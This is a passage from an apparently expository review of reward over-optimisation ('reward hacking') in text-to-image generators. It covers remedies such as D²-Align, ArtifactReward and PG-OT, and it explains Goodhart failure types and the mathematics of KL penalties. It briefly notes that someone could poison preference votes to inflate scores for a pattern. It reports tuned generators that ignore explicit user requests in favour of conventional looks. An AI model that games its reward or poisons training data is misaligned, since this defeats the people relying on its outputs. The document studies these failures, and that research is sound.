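D²-Align tries to remove the bonus from the reward. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt before scoring lowers the HPS of a glossy picture. Instead of choosing such words by hand, they learn a vector b that shifts the reward model's embedding of the prompt, e:

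e₊ = normalise(e + b),  e₋ = normalise(e − b)

shifted e = e₋ + ω · (e₊ − e₋)

They set ω to 1.5. In the first stage, they freeze the generator and fit b to maximise its pictures' scores against the shifted embedding. In the second, they freeze b and train the generator on the shifted score. Since the first stage raises the scores of pictures from the untuned generator, b probably points towards how those pictures look, so the method would loosely keep the generator near its starting point.

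Adding CLIP similarity to the reward, a simpler remedy, also recovered much of the lost fidelity. Flow-GRPO trained this way scored 0.343 on HPS and 0.636 on GenEval, the same as D²-Align trained with HPS alone. Its style coverage was only 0.133, compared with 0.253 for D²-Align. D²-Align's learned shift therefore mainly helped variety, and neither remedy restored the untuned generator's GenEval score.

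### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four ways optimisation can break the link between a goal and its proxy, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They were writing about policy and AI in general, and some of their categories fit image generators better than others.

Regressional failure is the mild kind, in which a high score is partly luck. The highest-scoring of 16 pictures of two dogs, for example, may have won because the reward model happens to overrate its background. This description fits only loosely, because a reward model makes the same error each time it scores the same picture, rather than a new random one, so an optimiser can find and exploit the error.

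Regressional failure also stays mild only if large errors are rare enough, as they are with normally distributed noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal correlate negatively among the highest values of the measure. Very high scores then mostly reflect very large errors, and quality can fall even though the score differs from it only by noise. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in their experiments mainly to extremal failure, but they allow for noise of this kind.

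Oversaturated colour is a good example of extremal failure, in which optimisation pushes images outside the range where the proxy was accurate. Suppose people usually preferred the more vivid of two pictures, and none of the training pictures was garish. A network could learn that more colour is better and keep giving higher scores to more colourful pictures, far beyond the point where people would object. Malformed anatomy fits this account less well, because ordinary generators often produce extra fingers. A picture with them need not be far from the training data, and the score may respond too little to the defect.

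Causal failure occurs when someone acts on a sign of success instead of on success itself. The huge text overlays are an example. In an ordinary picture of a shop, legible lettering indicates that the generator has drawn the sign properly. Enlarging the letters until they cover the shop also makes them legible, but it makes the picture worse. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve this category for interventions, as opposed to selection among existing cases. That distinction is less clear in image optimisation, because best-of-N selects among images while gradient methods change them, and both can produce the same overlay. One could equally class the overlay as extremal failure.

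The adversarial kind requires another agent with its own goals. Someone might plant false votes in a preference dataset so that pictures with a certain pattern score highly. Wang and colleagues mention poisoned data as one way reward models can acquire such errors. High-scoring grid textures are not adversarial in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, because a generator under training has no aims that compete with the developer's. The training program adjusts its weights to raise a score the developer chose. Researchers call these textures adversarial in a different sense, because they resemble the results of adversarial attacks on classifiers.

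### One generator, four rewards

Most reports of over-optimisation come from papers that propose a remedy and show one or two failures as motivation. Hong and colleagues compared rewards more systematically. They trained Janus-Pro, an open generator from the Chinese company DeepSeek that builds pictures token by token instead of removing noise. The runs lasted about 3,000 steps and used four rewards:

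- HPS;
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for the things named in a text;
- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt;
- HPS and the detector together.

Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered measures of composition and consistency with the prompt. The HPS-trained model's metrics collapsed shortly after step 1,200. Training on the detector or on ORM raised the trained score but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA, a measure of image quality. The combined reward produced steadier, moderate gains in both groups of measures. PickScore and two broader measures, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, did not rise consistently with any of the rewards.

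Optimising for HPS produced images with vibrant backgrounds and saturated colour, which persisted when the detector was part of the reward. The detector and ORM led to simpler scenes with the objects in the middle. Malformed objects appeared under all four rewards.

Hong and colleagues suspected that the scores were insensitive to visible artefacts. They tested this on 202 pairs of pictures, each pair made from the same prompt, with artefacts in only one of the two. A score was correct if it was higher for the picture without artefacts, and a tie counted as half a correct answer.

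| Score | Prefers the clean picture | Ties | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 53% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 51% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 68% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 65% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, guessing would usually score between 43% and 57%, so HPS did no better than chance. The aesthetic score fell slightly below that range, which suggests it may favour some of the features that accompany artefacts. The detector and ORM rarely scored the wrong picture higher, but they gave both pictures the same score on about seven pairs in ten. If a defect leaves a score unchanged, training on that score does not discourage it.

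Hong and colleagues propose a remedy called ArtifactReward, which uses a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL with seven billion parameters, to answer a yes-or-no question about whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The model's weights stay fixed, but an automatic procedure rewrites the question, using about 200 labelled pictures to find wordings that separate clean pictures from damaged ones. If the labelled pictures overlap with the test pairs, the 80% figure is too favourable.

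They then added ArtifactReward to each training reward and tested the generators on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o grades pictures. Its overall score is weighted 70% on consistency with the prompt, 20% on realism and 10% on aesthetics. T2I-R1 in the table is an existing recipe that combines four rewards.

| Training reward | 1B model | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B model | 7B with ArtifactReward |
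|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | – | 0.469 | – |
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.380 | 0.451 | 0.488 |
| Detector | 0.329 | 0.382 | 0.469 | 0.494 |
| ORM | 0.370 | 0.396 | 0.485 | 0.512 |
| HPS and detector | 0.379 | 0.401 | 0.516 | 0.523 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.392 | 0.404 | 0.516 | 0.535 |

ArtifactReward helped in every case, but mostly by making images more realistic; removing artefacts does not necessarily bring them closer to the prompt. For the smaller model trained on HPS, realism rose from 0.45 to 0.58 and the aesthetic grade fell from 0.61 to 0.55, while consistency with the prompt hardly changed (0.296 to 0.300). With the detector as the main reward, consistency rose more, from 0.291 to 0.315.

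The table also complicates the claim that all these rewards led to reward hacking. By GPT-4o's grades, every reward, including HPS, improved the smaller model. Only the larger model trained on HPS ended up below its starting point overall, with lower consistency and realism but a higher aesthetic grade. If GPT-4o's grades stand in for the true objective, this is the only case here that meets Laidlaw and colleagues' strict definition of reward hacking, in which the optimised generator does worse than the untuned one. The smaller model, being weaker, may have had more room to improve before errors in the reward dominated.

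### Whether unequal ceilings are to blame

Ba and colleagues trace over-optimisation to two causes. One is the use of weak reward models, those that predict human choices poorly. The other is that prompts have different ceilings. The best acceptable picture of a plain grey wall may score far below the best acceptable picture of a sunset. Yet many training methods minimise a loss with one constant C for all prompts,

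L(x) = C − [w₁R₁(x) + … + w_K R_K(x)]

where R₁ to R_K are the rewards for picture x and w₁ to w_K their weights. If C lies above the ceiling for the grey wall, Ba and colleagues argue, training keeps pushing after the score has reached the highest value that an acceptable picture can have. Only shortcuts can raise it further.

Minimising the loss means raising the score without limit, and C has no effect on this. Training uses the gradient of the loss, and a constant has zero gradient, so setting C to 1, setting it to 1,000 or leaving it out gives the same updates.

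Pictures can also become too glossy when all prompts have the same ceiling. Suppose people value an amount of gloss g at g − g², which is highest at g = 0.5. A reward model trained only on slightly glossy pictures might score it at g. That score always rises with gloss, so optimising for it pushes pictures for every prompt past 0.5.

The score can be misleading even well below the ceiling. Suppose acceptable pictures of a fly score up to 7, the ceiling, and the current one scores 5. A picture without a fly that scores 6 would count as an improvement. The paper would not class it as hacked, because the formal definition requires at least one reward to exceed its ceiling. The link between ceilings and hacking is therefore partly built into the definition.

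Score ceilings matter for deciding when to stop optimising. If the loss is the squared distance between an image's score and a target, the gradient shrinks as the score approaches the target and is zero when the score reaches it. Because ceilings differ between prompts, a single target would stop some prompts too late and others too early, so separate targets make sense.

PG-OT, a method proposed by Ba and colleagues, sets such targets. For each prompt, they generate 50 pictures with the untuned generator and keep those that no other picture dominates, which form the Pareto frontier. One picture dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. Optimal transport then pairs the scores of new pictures with points on the frontier so that the total squared distance between them is as small as possible, and training reduces that distance. In this first phase,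 the targets are scores that the untuned generator has already achieved.

Every 100 steps, GPT-4o compares the current images with examples of known damage. If it finds damage, the program drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. This removed HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, leaving ICT and HP. From step 800, the frontier came from newly generated images, so the targets could rise.

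To evaluate the result, Ba and colleagues introduce two measures that count individual pictures. The joint domination rate (JDR) is the share of pictures that score higher than the untuned generator's picture on every reward. The joint collapse rate (JCR) is the share that score lower on every reward. With four unrelated rewards and no real change, each rate would be about 1 in 16, or 6%.

| Method | JDR, ICT and HP | JDR, four rewards | JCR, four rewards |
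|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 23.8% | 8.1% | 9.1% |
| HPS alone | 20.8% | 8.0% | 3.1% |
| HP alone | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Best weighted sum by JCR | 28.3% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Separate ceilings, weighted sum | 29.8% | 13.7% | 3.5% |
| Separate ceilings, squared error | 28.3% | 10.8% | 6.7% |
| PG-OT | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

The two rows with separate ceilings directly test the theory, since they use a target for each prompt without optimal transport. Neither clearly beats an ordinary weighted sum, and both have a higher collapse rate, so separate ceilings alone don't explain why PG-OT works.

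PG-OT finished its training on ICT and HP, so the large lead in the first column is less informative than it looks. It treats these two scores as the "strong" rewards because each predicted human choices with 88% accuracy, against 73% for HPS and 60% for CLIP. Part of that test used the dataset that the team had built to train ICT and HP, so the 88% figures may be too high.

The human comparison is better evidence. Ten annotators judged pictures for 300 prompts on fidelity and appeal. They preferred PG-OT to the untuned generator in 76% of comparisons, to the weighted sum in 80% and to training on HP alone in 61%. The closest competitor was training on HP, which scores the picture without the prompt. Because the verdicts combine fidelity with appeal, it is unclear how much of the improvement was in following the prompt.

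### How researchers detect over-optimisation

The usual warning sign of over-optimisation is a fall in the average held-out reward, but that average can rise even when fewer than half the pictures improve. In the comparison by Ba and colleagues, the generator trained on CLIP had a higher average HPS than the untuned one (0.292 against 0.286), although only 47% of its pictures beat their untuned counterparts on HPS. Slightly more of its pictures got worse on all four rewards than improved on all four.

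Average scores can also change too late to warn of damage. For one prompt that Ba and colleagues followed through training, human experts saw damage caused by HPS from step 200 onwards. At that step, the average HPS was only 1% lower than at step 100, and ICT and HP had risen. CLIP had fallen by 7%, but average CLIP scores differ so much between prompts that it would be hard to set one alarm threshold for all of them. A statistic based on KL divergence jumped at step 200 and was low again at step 300.

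Judge models examine the pictures directly. On 200 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human experts 90.5% of the time about whether reward hacking was present, and two open models agreed 87.5% and 84% of the time. These judges had descriptions and examples of the damage each reward typically causes, so they might miss new kinds of damage. UnifiedReward's 92 ties on the artefact test suggest that a general judge can be much less sensitive.

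Held-out rewards are a weaker check when they resemble the target reward. HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor all start from CLIP's image encoder. If the encoder gives two images the same vector, any score computed from that vector and the same prompt will be the same for both, however many human votes were used to train the scorer. Fine-tuning the encoder can restore some of the lost distinctions, but only those that affected the votes. Both the target and the held-out reward could therefore miss a malformed hand that barely changes the vector.

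Chen and colleagues found that Flow-GRPO training on HPS-v2.1 cut GenEval from 0.663 to 0.517. PickScore barely moved, from 0.240 to 0.239, so on its own it would have given almost no sign of trouble. The encoder that PickScore shares with HPS-v2.1 cannot fully explain this, because ImageReward, which uses BLIP, rose from 1.67 to 1.70, while plain CLIP similarity fell from 0.315 to 0.283. ImageReward and PickScore both learned from overall preferences, which can favour looks over fidelity to the prompt.

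A reward model's network affects the errors that optimisation produces. *DiT-Reward* (2026) trained a reward model on the same data as HPSv3, but built it on a diffusion network instead of a vision-language model. Generators optimised for the two developed different biases. The paper suggests this is probably because the diffusion network captures structure better, while the vision-language model is better at following text. A held-out reward is therefore most useful if both its network and its training data differ from those of the target reward. A test such as GenEval also checks content without relying on preference votes.

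Human votes remain the final check, provided that voters judge fidelity to the prompt separately from visual appeal. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), which trains generators to render text, uses pairwise votes because reward models cannot show whether the images are better. It reports separate votes on text accuracy and visual quality. Voters generally preferred its method for visual quality, but the method was only competitive on text accuracy, a difference that a single overall vote would have hidden. The comparison covered only 30 prompts, too few to detect small losses of fidelity.

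## When the prompt asks for what most raters dislike

Most of the failures described so far come from scores that don't match what people like. Few people would choose a picture with a malformed hand, and a better reward model would give it a lower score. The problem is different when a user asks for a blurred, gloomy photograph or an angry face. If most raters would choose a sharp, cheerful picture anyway, more votes or a larger network would only make the reward model more reliably give that picture the higher score.

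In *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) looked for this conflict in the common reward models and in ten generators. They later presented the work at the machine learning conference ICML as the position paper *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2026). They call an image "anti-aesthetic" only when the user has deliberately asked for something people usually avoid, so blur that nobody requested is still a defect.

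### Three hundred prompts for unattractive pictures

The researchers took 300 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and used the vision-language model Qwen3-VL to rewrite each one as a request for an image with two to four unfavourable traits. They drew the traits from descriptions of bad ratings in the guidelines for VisionReward, a dataset in which people rate separate qualities such as clarity, colour, lighting and emotion. One altered prompt asks for a skier in a chaotic picture with heavy blur and noise.

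Each generator made one picture from the original caption and one from the altered prompt. Qwen3-VL judged which picture fitted the altered prompt better, or declared a tie. To check the judge, 18 people each labelled ten of 40 cases. Excluding ties, the judge agreed with their averaged answers 92% of the time, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly lie between 80% and 97%. The check also left out pictures that might upset the volunteers, so it barely covers grim or frightening images.

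The next step was to score both pictures against the altered prompt and see whether the one that fit it better scored higher. Of the models in the table, only CLIP-L and BLIP-L had not been trained on preference votes.

| Score | Agreement with the judge | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 38% | 0.39 |
| HPSv2.1 | 57% | 0.53 |
| MPS | 71% | 0.58 |
| ImageReward | 76% | 0.71 |
| Original HPS | 84% | 0.65 |
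| PickScore | 85% | 0.71 |
| CLIP-L | 91% | 0.81 |
| BLIP-L | 97% | 0.89 |

HPSv3 did worse than chance. Because CLIP and BLIP did well, Guo and colleagues conclude that small models could handle the prompts and that preference training introduced the bias.

The high percentages are less impressive than they look, because the published figures for CLIP imply that the altered prompt's own picture was the right answer in roughly nine pairs out of ten. A score that always favoured this uglier picture would also have reached about 90%. AUROC is more informative because it measures whether a score's margin in favour of the altered prompt's picture is larger when that picture is the better fit. CLIP and BLIP are still well ahead on this measure. The imbalance also doesn't explain the poor result of HPSv3, which usually gave the higher score to the picture that ignored the request.

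The three versions of HPS get worse, from 84% to 57% to 38%, although each was meant to predict human choices better than the last. This would be expected if matching average taste more closely made the scorer worse at judging unusual requests, but the versions also differ in their training pictures and instructions to annotators. PickScore, trained on users' votes on their own prompts, did much better than HPSv3, which was trained largely on annotators' judgements of other people's prompts.

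The volunteers judged which picture fitted the prompt, not which one they liked. The test therefore doesn't show whether HPSv3 is reproducing what raters would choose or extrapolating badly to requests that were rare in its training data. If it is extrapolating badly, votes on more prompts of this kind could fix the prediction error.

### Generators before and after tuning

The same prompts show how far a generator departs from its usual look when asked. In the next table, "success" means the judge found that the second picture fit the altered prompt better than the first picture did. The last two columns give average HPSv3 scores against the original caption, so a large drop between them means the pictures became less conventionally attractive.

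| Generator | Success | HPSv3, original caption | HPSv3, altered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 56% | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux (FLUX.1-dev tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP) | 36% | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 78% | 12.1 | 7.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 71% | 11.7 | 6.5 |
| The same, tuned on GenEval | 72% | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | 69% | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| Nano Banana | 99% | 12.1 | 2.7 |

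DanceFlux gives the clearest evidence of harm. Its success rate is 20 points below that of its base generator, far more than chance would produce with 300 prompts, and asking for an ugly picture lowered its average HPSv3 score by only about one point. Guo and colleagues also had DanceFlux and FLUX.1 Krea rework successful anti-aesthetic pictures from Nano Banana, a closed generator from Google, using the altered prompts. HPSv3 scores rose by 3.1 points with DanceFlux and 2.2 with Krea. Both generators made the pictures more conventional, even though the prompts asked for anti-aesthetic pictures and the starting pictures already were.

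The result for Stable Diffusion 3.5 is weaker. Tuning on PickScore with Flow-GRPO lowered success by two points, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.57). Yet on the altered prompts, the tuned generator's pictures scored about four points higher on HPSv3 than the base generator's. These results can both be true because the judge counted even a slight advantage as success, so a generator still succeeds if it adds a faint blur where the user wanted a heavy one.

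FLUX.1 Krea and Nano Banana show that a model can make attractive images by default and still follow prompts that ask for something else. For ordinary captions, both score about the same on HPSv3 as FLUX.1-dev, but their images change much more when the prompt asks for it. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* presents Krea as an "opinionated" model that avoids the oversaturated "AI look". Its developers tuned it towards their own taste instead of a general average. They also started from a rawer version of FLUX than FLUX.1-dev, so either difference could explain the result. Nano Banana's near-perfect record has no clear explanation because its training is not public.

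### Angry faces and unattractive faces

DanceFlux might have failed on the altered prompts because heavy optimisation had damaged its general ability to follow prompts. FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score also fell after training on HPS-v2.1 with the same method, DanceGRPO, and GenEval contains no requests for ugliness. A test with emotions helps to separate the two explanations.

Guo and colleagues asked several generators for faces with a named emotion and used BLIP to measure the match. DanceFlux scored lower than FLUX.1-dev on anger (0.27 versus 0.51), fear and sadness, but higher on happiness (0.61 versus 0.50). The damage was therefore mostly to the unpleasant emotions, and general damage would not explain why happy faces improved.

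To test the reward models, the researchers had Nano Banana make pictures of happiness and then edit them to show anger, fear or sadness, changing as little else as possible. Each reward model then scored the happy picture and the edited one against a prompt that described the negative emotion. The table shows how often the edited picture scored higher.

| Score | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
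| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 scored the happy face higher 81% of the time. BLIP's results suggest that the emotions were easy to see. But every negative picture was an edited copy of a happy one, and if editing slightly damaged the picture, a score sensitive to image quality would fall for that reason too. Editing angry faces into happy ones would have tested this.

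Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), a separate group, provide stronger evidence on faces in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*. They used the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the starting noise for 20 steps to raise HPSv2.1, for 5,000 images per generator. A separate network estimated attractiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. PixArt-α followed the prompt before optimisation, with an average attractiveness of 0.15, but optimisation raised this to 0.87 while HPSv2.1 rose from 0.284 to 0.348. The score increased as the faces became the opposite of what the prompt described, even though HPSv2.1 takes the prompt into account. The effect was smaller with SDXL-Turbo, where attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

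Mannering and colleagues also have evidence that the bias starts with the raters. They told 47 participants that all the faces they saw were AI-generated, although half were real photographs, and asked them to rank the faces in sets of four. Among the real photographs, participants tended to rank faces higher if they later rated them as more attractive. This happened even when participants were told to judge only fidelity and quality, though the effect was weaker than when they were told to judge by aesthetic preference. The ratings came after the rankings and may have been influenced by them. The participants also never saw a prompt asking for an unattractive face, so the study doesn't show whether the bias would survive an explicit request.

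Their correction adjusts each score S using the estimated attractiveness A:

adjusted S = S + β₀ · A + β₁

The constants β₀ and β₁ are chosen to keep the scores close to their old values while removing as much information about attractiveness as possible. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures whose prompts did not mention attractiveness, this cut the correlation between HPSv3 and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. Because the formula doesn't use the prompt, it can remove a score's general bias towards pretty faces, but it can't raise the score of an unattractive face when the prompt asks for one.

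### Photographs and paintings

Guo and colleagues also scored pictures that were not AI-generated, so their odd features could not be a generator's errors. One set contains 2,928 real photographs with deliberate blur, ghostly shapes or similar effects, and HPSv3 ranks these below the output of many AI generators. Another contains about 10,000 artworks from LAPIS, a dataset of rated art, and some reward models rank these below the output of early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4.

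A language model wrote a factual caption for each painting, and the reward models scored the painting against it. HPSv3 gave Munch's *The Scream* 5.23 and Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73. Nano Banana's pictures for the ordinary captions averaged 12.1 with a standard deviation of 3.0, so the Matisse is about three and a half standard deviations below that average.

Scores built for generated images may be unreliable for paintings. Guo and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that a generator trained on such scores will learn to avoid these styles whatever the cause. Low scores alone don't show this, because preference scores for different prompts aren't directly comparable. The gap between 1.73 for one caption and 12.1 for others is therefore weak evidence. A low score for a Fauvist painting does harm if a glossier, less Fauvist picture would score higher for the same caption.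 Unlike the paintings and photographs, the 300 altered prompts test for this kind of preference.

### The average rater and the person typing

Guo and colleagues accept that average taste exists as a statistic, but they object to letting it override what a particular user has said. They compare an aligned generator to a fruit sorter that throws out every sour pineapple, including the one a customer ordered. Ugliness also has uses in satire and protest. One of their prompts was for an anti-war image that shows the horror of war. DanceFlux produced a clean picture with a warm feel, which got an HPSv3 score of 15.0, the highest of five generators. They call this a form of "censorship", though they allow that it was probably unintended, and they decline to measure how much critical force such pictures lose.

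In their conference poster, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) add a longer-term worry that people will adapt to the generator, which they call "reversed alignment". A user who asks for decay or grief and keeps getting polished pictures may come to accept them as good output. Such pictures also fill social media, where they shape what the public expects and so influence the votes in the next preference dataset. This is plausible, but the experiments measured pictures and scores, and testing whether tastes shift would require following users over time. *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* makes a related historical argument, that a reward model trained on Parisian taste of the 1860s would have scored Manet's *Olympia* below the average academic painting.

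There is still a good case for attractive defaults. Someone who types "a portrait of my grandmother's village" without mentioning style probably doesn't want murky light. Many of the traits in the altered prompts, such as noise or a badly drawn main object, are defects in almost every other setting, and a score that didn't penalise them would work poorly for ordinary requests. The prompts also came from a rating guide, so they don't show how often real users ask for such things.

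Some developers deliberately choose attractive defaults while trying to put the prompt first. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for matching the prompt that ignores beauty, then an aesthetic reward, and finally a portrait reward that explicitly promotes facial attractiveness. Whether this order protects a request for a plain face depends on how much weight the first reward has when the others conflict with it.

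HPSv3 and HPSv2.1 often give higher scores to pictures that contradict an explicit request for something unattractive, and optimising hard for HPSv2.1 can make a generator produce such pictures. Qwen3-VL both wrote the altered prompts and graded the results, but DanceFlux's 20-point fall and the change in PixArt-α's faces are too large to explain by grading errors. The data don't show that all aesthetic tuning has this effect, since the PickScore result is ambiguous and Krea follows these prompts better than FLUX.1-dev does.

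Learning each user's taste instead of averaging preferences has so far brought modest gains. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026), a personalised model predicted users' choices between pictures with 66.3% accuracy, against 64.3% for HPSv3. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) reached around 90% by learning how much weight a user gives to each of several scores, but its users were synthetic and their choices came from weighted sums of those same scores.

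A taste profile would also miss many of these requests. Someone who nearly always likes bright, sharp pictures may want one bleak image for a poster about a polluted river. The evidence for that wish is in the prompt, and a profile built from past choices would count against it. Guo and colleagues instead want to let users set how strongly general preference applies. Another option is a gate that infers this from the prompt's wording and reduces the aesthetic reward when the wording sets strict requirements for style.

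## How a penalty on distance from the base generator works

A developer who can't correct the reward model can still limit how far optimisation moves the generator, usually by subtracting a proximity penalty that grows with distance from a starting point. The most common penalty uses KL divergence to measure distance from the base generator. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) give two reasons for it in *PRDP*, a method for tuning diffusion models: it preserves the base generator's general abilities, and it keeps pictures close to those on which the reward model is accurate.

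For a single prompt, training with the penalty tries to maximise

F(π) = J(π, S) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the base generator, π is the generator in training, and J(π, S) is the average target reward S over the pictures π makes. The penalty weight β says how many points of score one nat of divergence costs.

### The best generator under the penalty

The generator that maximises F has an exact formula. To find it, write the KL divergence out in full and put everything under one sum over all possible pictures x:

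F(π) = Σ π(x) · [S(x) − β · log(π(x) / π₀(x))]

Then take out the factor −β. Since S(x)/β is the logarithm of exp(S(x)/β), the score can move inside the logarithm:

F(π) = −β · Σ π(x) · log( π(x) / [π₀(x) · exp(S(x)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets is almost a probability distribution, except that its values don't add up to 1. Dividing by their total, Z, corrects this:

Z = Σ π₀(x) · exp(S(x)/β)

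π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(S(x)/β) / Z

Replacing the bracket with Z · π*(x) gives

F(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So the best generator is π*, often called the reward-tilted distribution. Its probability for each picture is the base probability multiplied by exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

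Z drops out when two pictures are compared:

π*(x₁) / π*(x₂) = [π₀(x₁) / π₀(x₂)] · exp([S(x₁) − S(x₂)] / β)

He and colleagues use this ratio to show where the penalty doesn't help. If the base generator makes two pictures equally often, the score alone determines which becomes more common, so any error in how it ranks them carries over to the output at every β. If the two pictures have equal scores, their ratio stays the same as under the base generator. He and colleagues count this as a fault too, because a good picture that was rare under the base generator stays rare.

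The score lead a picture needs to become as common as another grows only with the logarithm of how much rarer it is under the base generator. A picture that the base generator makes a tenth as often as the other needs a lead of 2.3β points, and one it makes a thousandth as often needs 6.9β.

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, but multiplying the scores by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. A value of β therefore means little without the scale of the score. Deng and colleagues used values from 0.000003 to 10 in experiments with different rewards. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the exponential of a score difference is the predicted odds of preference, so β = 1 multiplies the ratio of two images' probabilities by those odds. If the reward model predicts that three people in four would choose x₁ over x₂, the probability of x₁ relative to x₂ becomes three times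 what it was under the base generator.

### The missing fly, with numbers

Suppose the prompt is "a fly" and the base generator makes a plain fly 70% of the time, a stylised fly 29.9% of the time and a glamorous picture without a fly 0.1% of the time. The reward model scores them 5, 6 and 9. A picture's true value is its score if it contains a fly and zero otherwise. The table shows π* for several penalty weights.

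| β | Plain fly | Stylised fly | No fly | Average score | Average true value | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base generator | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 5.30 | 5.29 | 0 |
| 2 | 58.3% | 41.1% | 0.6% | 5.44 | 5.38 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 44.7% | 51.9% | 3.5% | 5.66 | 5.34 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 11.9% | 37.5% | 50.6% | 7.40 | 2.84 | 3.03 |
| 0.25 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 8.99 | 0.01 | 6.88 |

For β = 1, the calculation multiplies the base probabilities by exp(5), exp(6) and exp(9). Dividing the three products by exp(5) gives 0.70, 0.299 × 2.72 = 0.81 and 0.001 × 54.6 = 0.055, which add up to 1.57. The flyless picture's probability is 0.055/1.57, or 3.5%.

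Halving β from 1 to 0.5 raises that share from one picture in 29 to one in two. The change is abrupt because β acts inside an exponential. The flyless picture becomes more common than the stylised fly once β falls below 3/log 299, or about 0.53, where its three-point lead in score offsets its rarity. As β decreases, true value peaks at 5.39 when β is about 1.4 and then falls, while the average score keeps rising. A penalised objective can therefore over-optimise if β is too small, even when it is solved perfectly. In this example, the best β gains only a tenth of a point of true value.

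Now suppose the base generator omits the fly 5% of the time, draws a plain fly 66.5% of the time and draws a stylised one 28.5% of the time. The share of pictures without a fly rises to 25% at β = 2, 65% at β = 1 and 98% at β = 0.5. No penalty weight can bring it below 5%, because tilting always increases the share of the highest-scoring picture. The penalty therefore offers little protection against errors that are already common in the base generator, though it can limit rare ones.

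The direction of the KL divergence adds to the problem. KL(π ‖ π₀) averages over the tuned generator's own pictures, so it leaves out any kind of picture that the generator has stopped making. At β = 1, switching entirely to pictures without a fly incurs a penalty of log 20, or 3.0 points, which is less than the 3.5 points it adds to the average score. *ARMOR* (2026) describes the same weakness in language models, which can collapse onto a few "shortcut" outputs with little penalty if the base model already produces them.

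The opposite divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), averages over the base generator's pictures and becomes infinite if the tuned generator assigns zero probability to any of them. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) uses this direction in a supervised version of its method, where it amounts to continued training on the base generator's output. This penalty prevents outright collapse, but it also preserves the 5% of pictures without a fly.

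### From finished pictures to denoising steps

The penalty is easy to compute for a language model, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. The probability density of a diffusion model's picture can't be computed this way. When the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, it follows a path x₀, x₁, …, x_T from the starting noise x₀ to the finished picture x_T. The probability density of one path is a product of simple factors, one per step. But many paths can end in the same picture, so the picture's probability density is an integral over all of them, and no practical method computes that integral for images made of many thousands of numbers.

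Fan and colleagues therefore penalise the difference between whole paths. The two divergences are related by

KL(paths) = KL(finished pictures) + average KL(earlier path, given the finished picture)

The last term can't be negative, so the divergence between paths is at least as large as the divergence between finished pictures. Both generators draw their starting noise from the same distribution, which means that only the steps contribute:

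KL(finished pictures) ≤ Σ average KL( π(xᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ) ‖ π₀(xᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ) )

where the sum runs over the denoising steps. Each step is a draw from a normal distribution whose mean comes from the network and whose variance σᵢ² is fixed. With μ for the tuned generator's mean and μ₀ for the base generator's, the KL divergence for one step is

‖μ(xᵢ) − μ₀(xᵢ)‖² / (2σᵢ²)

The training program computes the penalty by running the current and base generators on the same noisy picture and measuring the squared distance between their outputs. Fan and colleagues add up these squared distances along paths sampled from the current generator. They leave one term out of the exact gradient to save computation.

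If the sum is 2 nats, the finished pictures differ by at most 2 nats and possibly by much less, because two generators can reach the same pictures by different paths. The penalty discourages these harmless differences as well as the harmful ones. Deng and colleagues prove that training maximises a lower bound on F.

*Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best generator's distribution of pictures generally differs from π* because of the starting noise. Training changes the steps but not the distribution of the starting noise. For each starting noise, the best generator tilts the distribution of pictures that the base generator could make from it, but it can't move probability from one starting noise to another.

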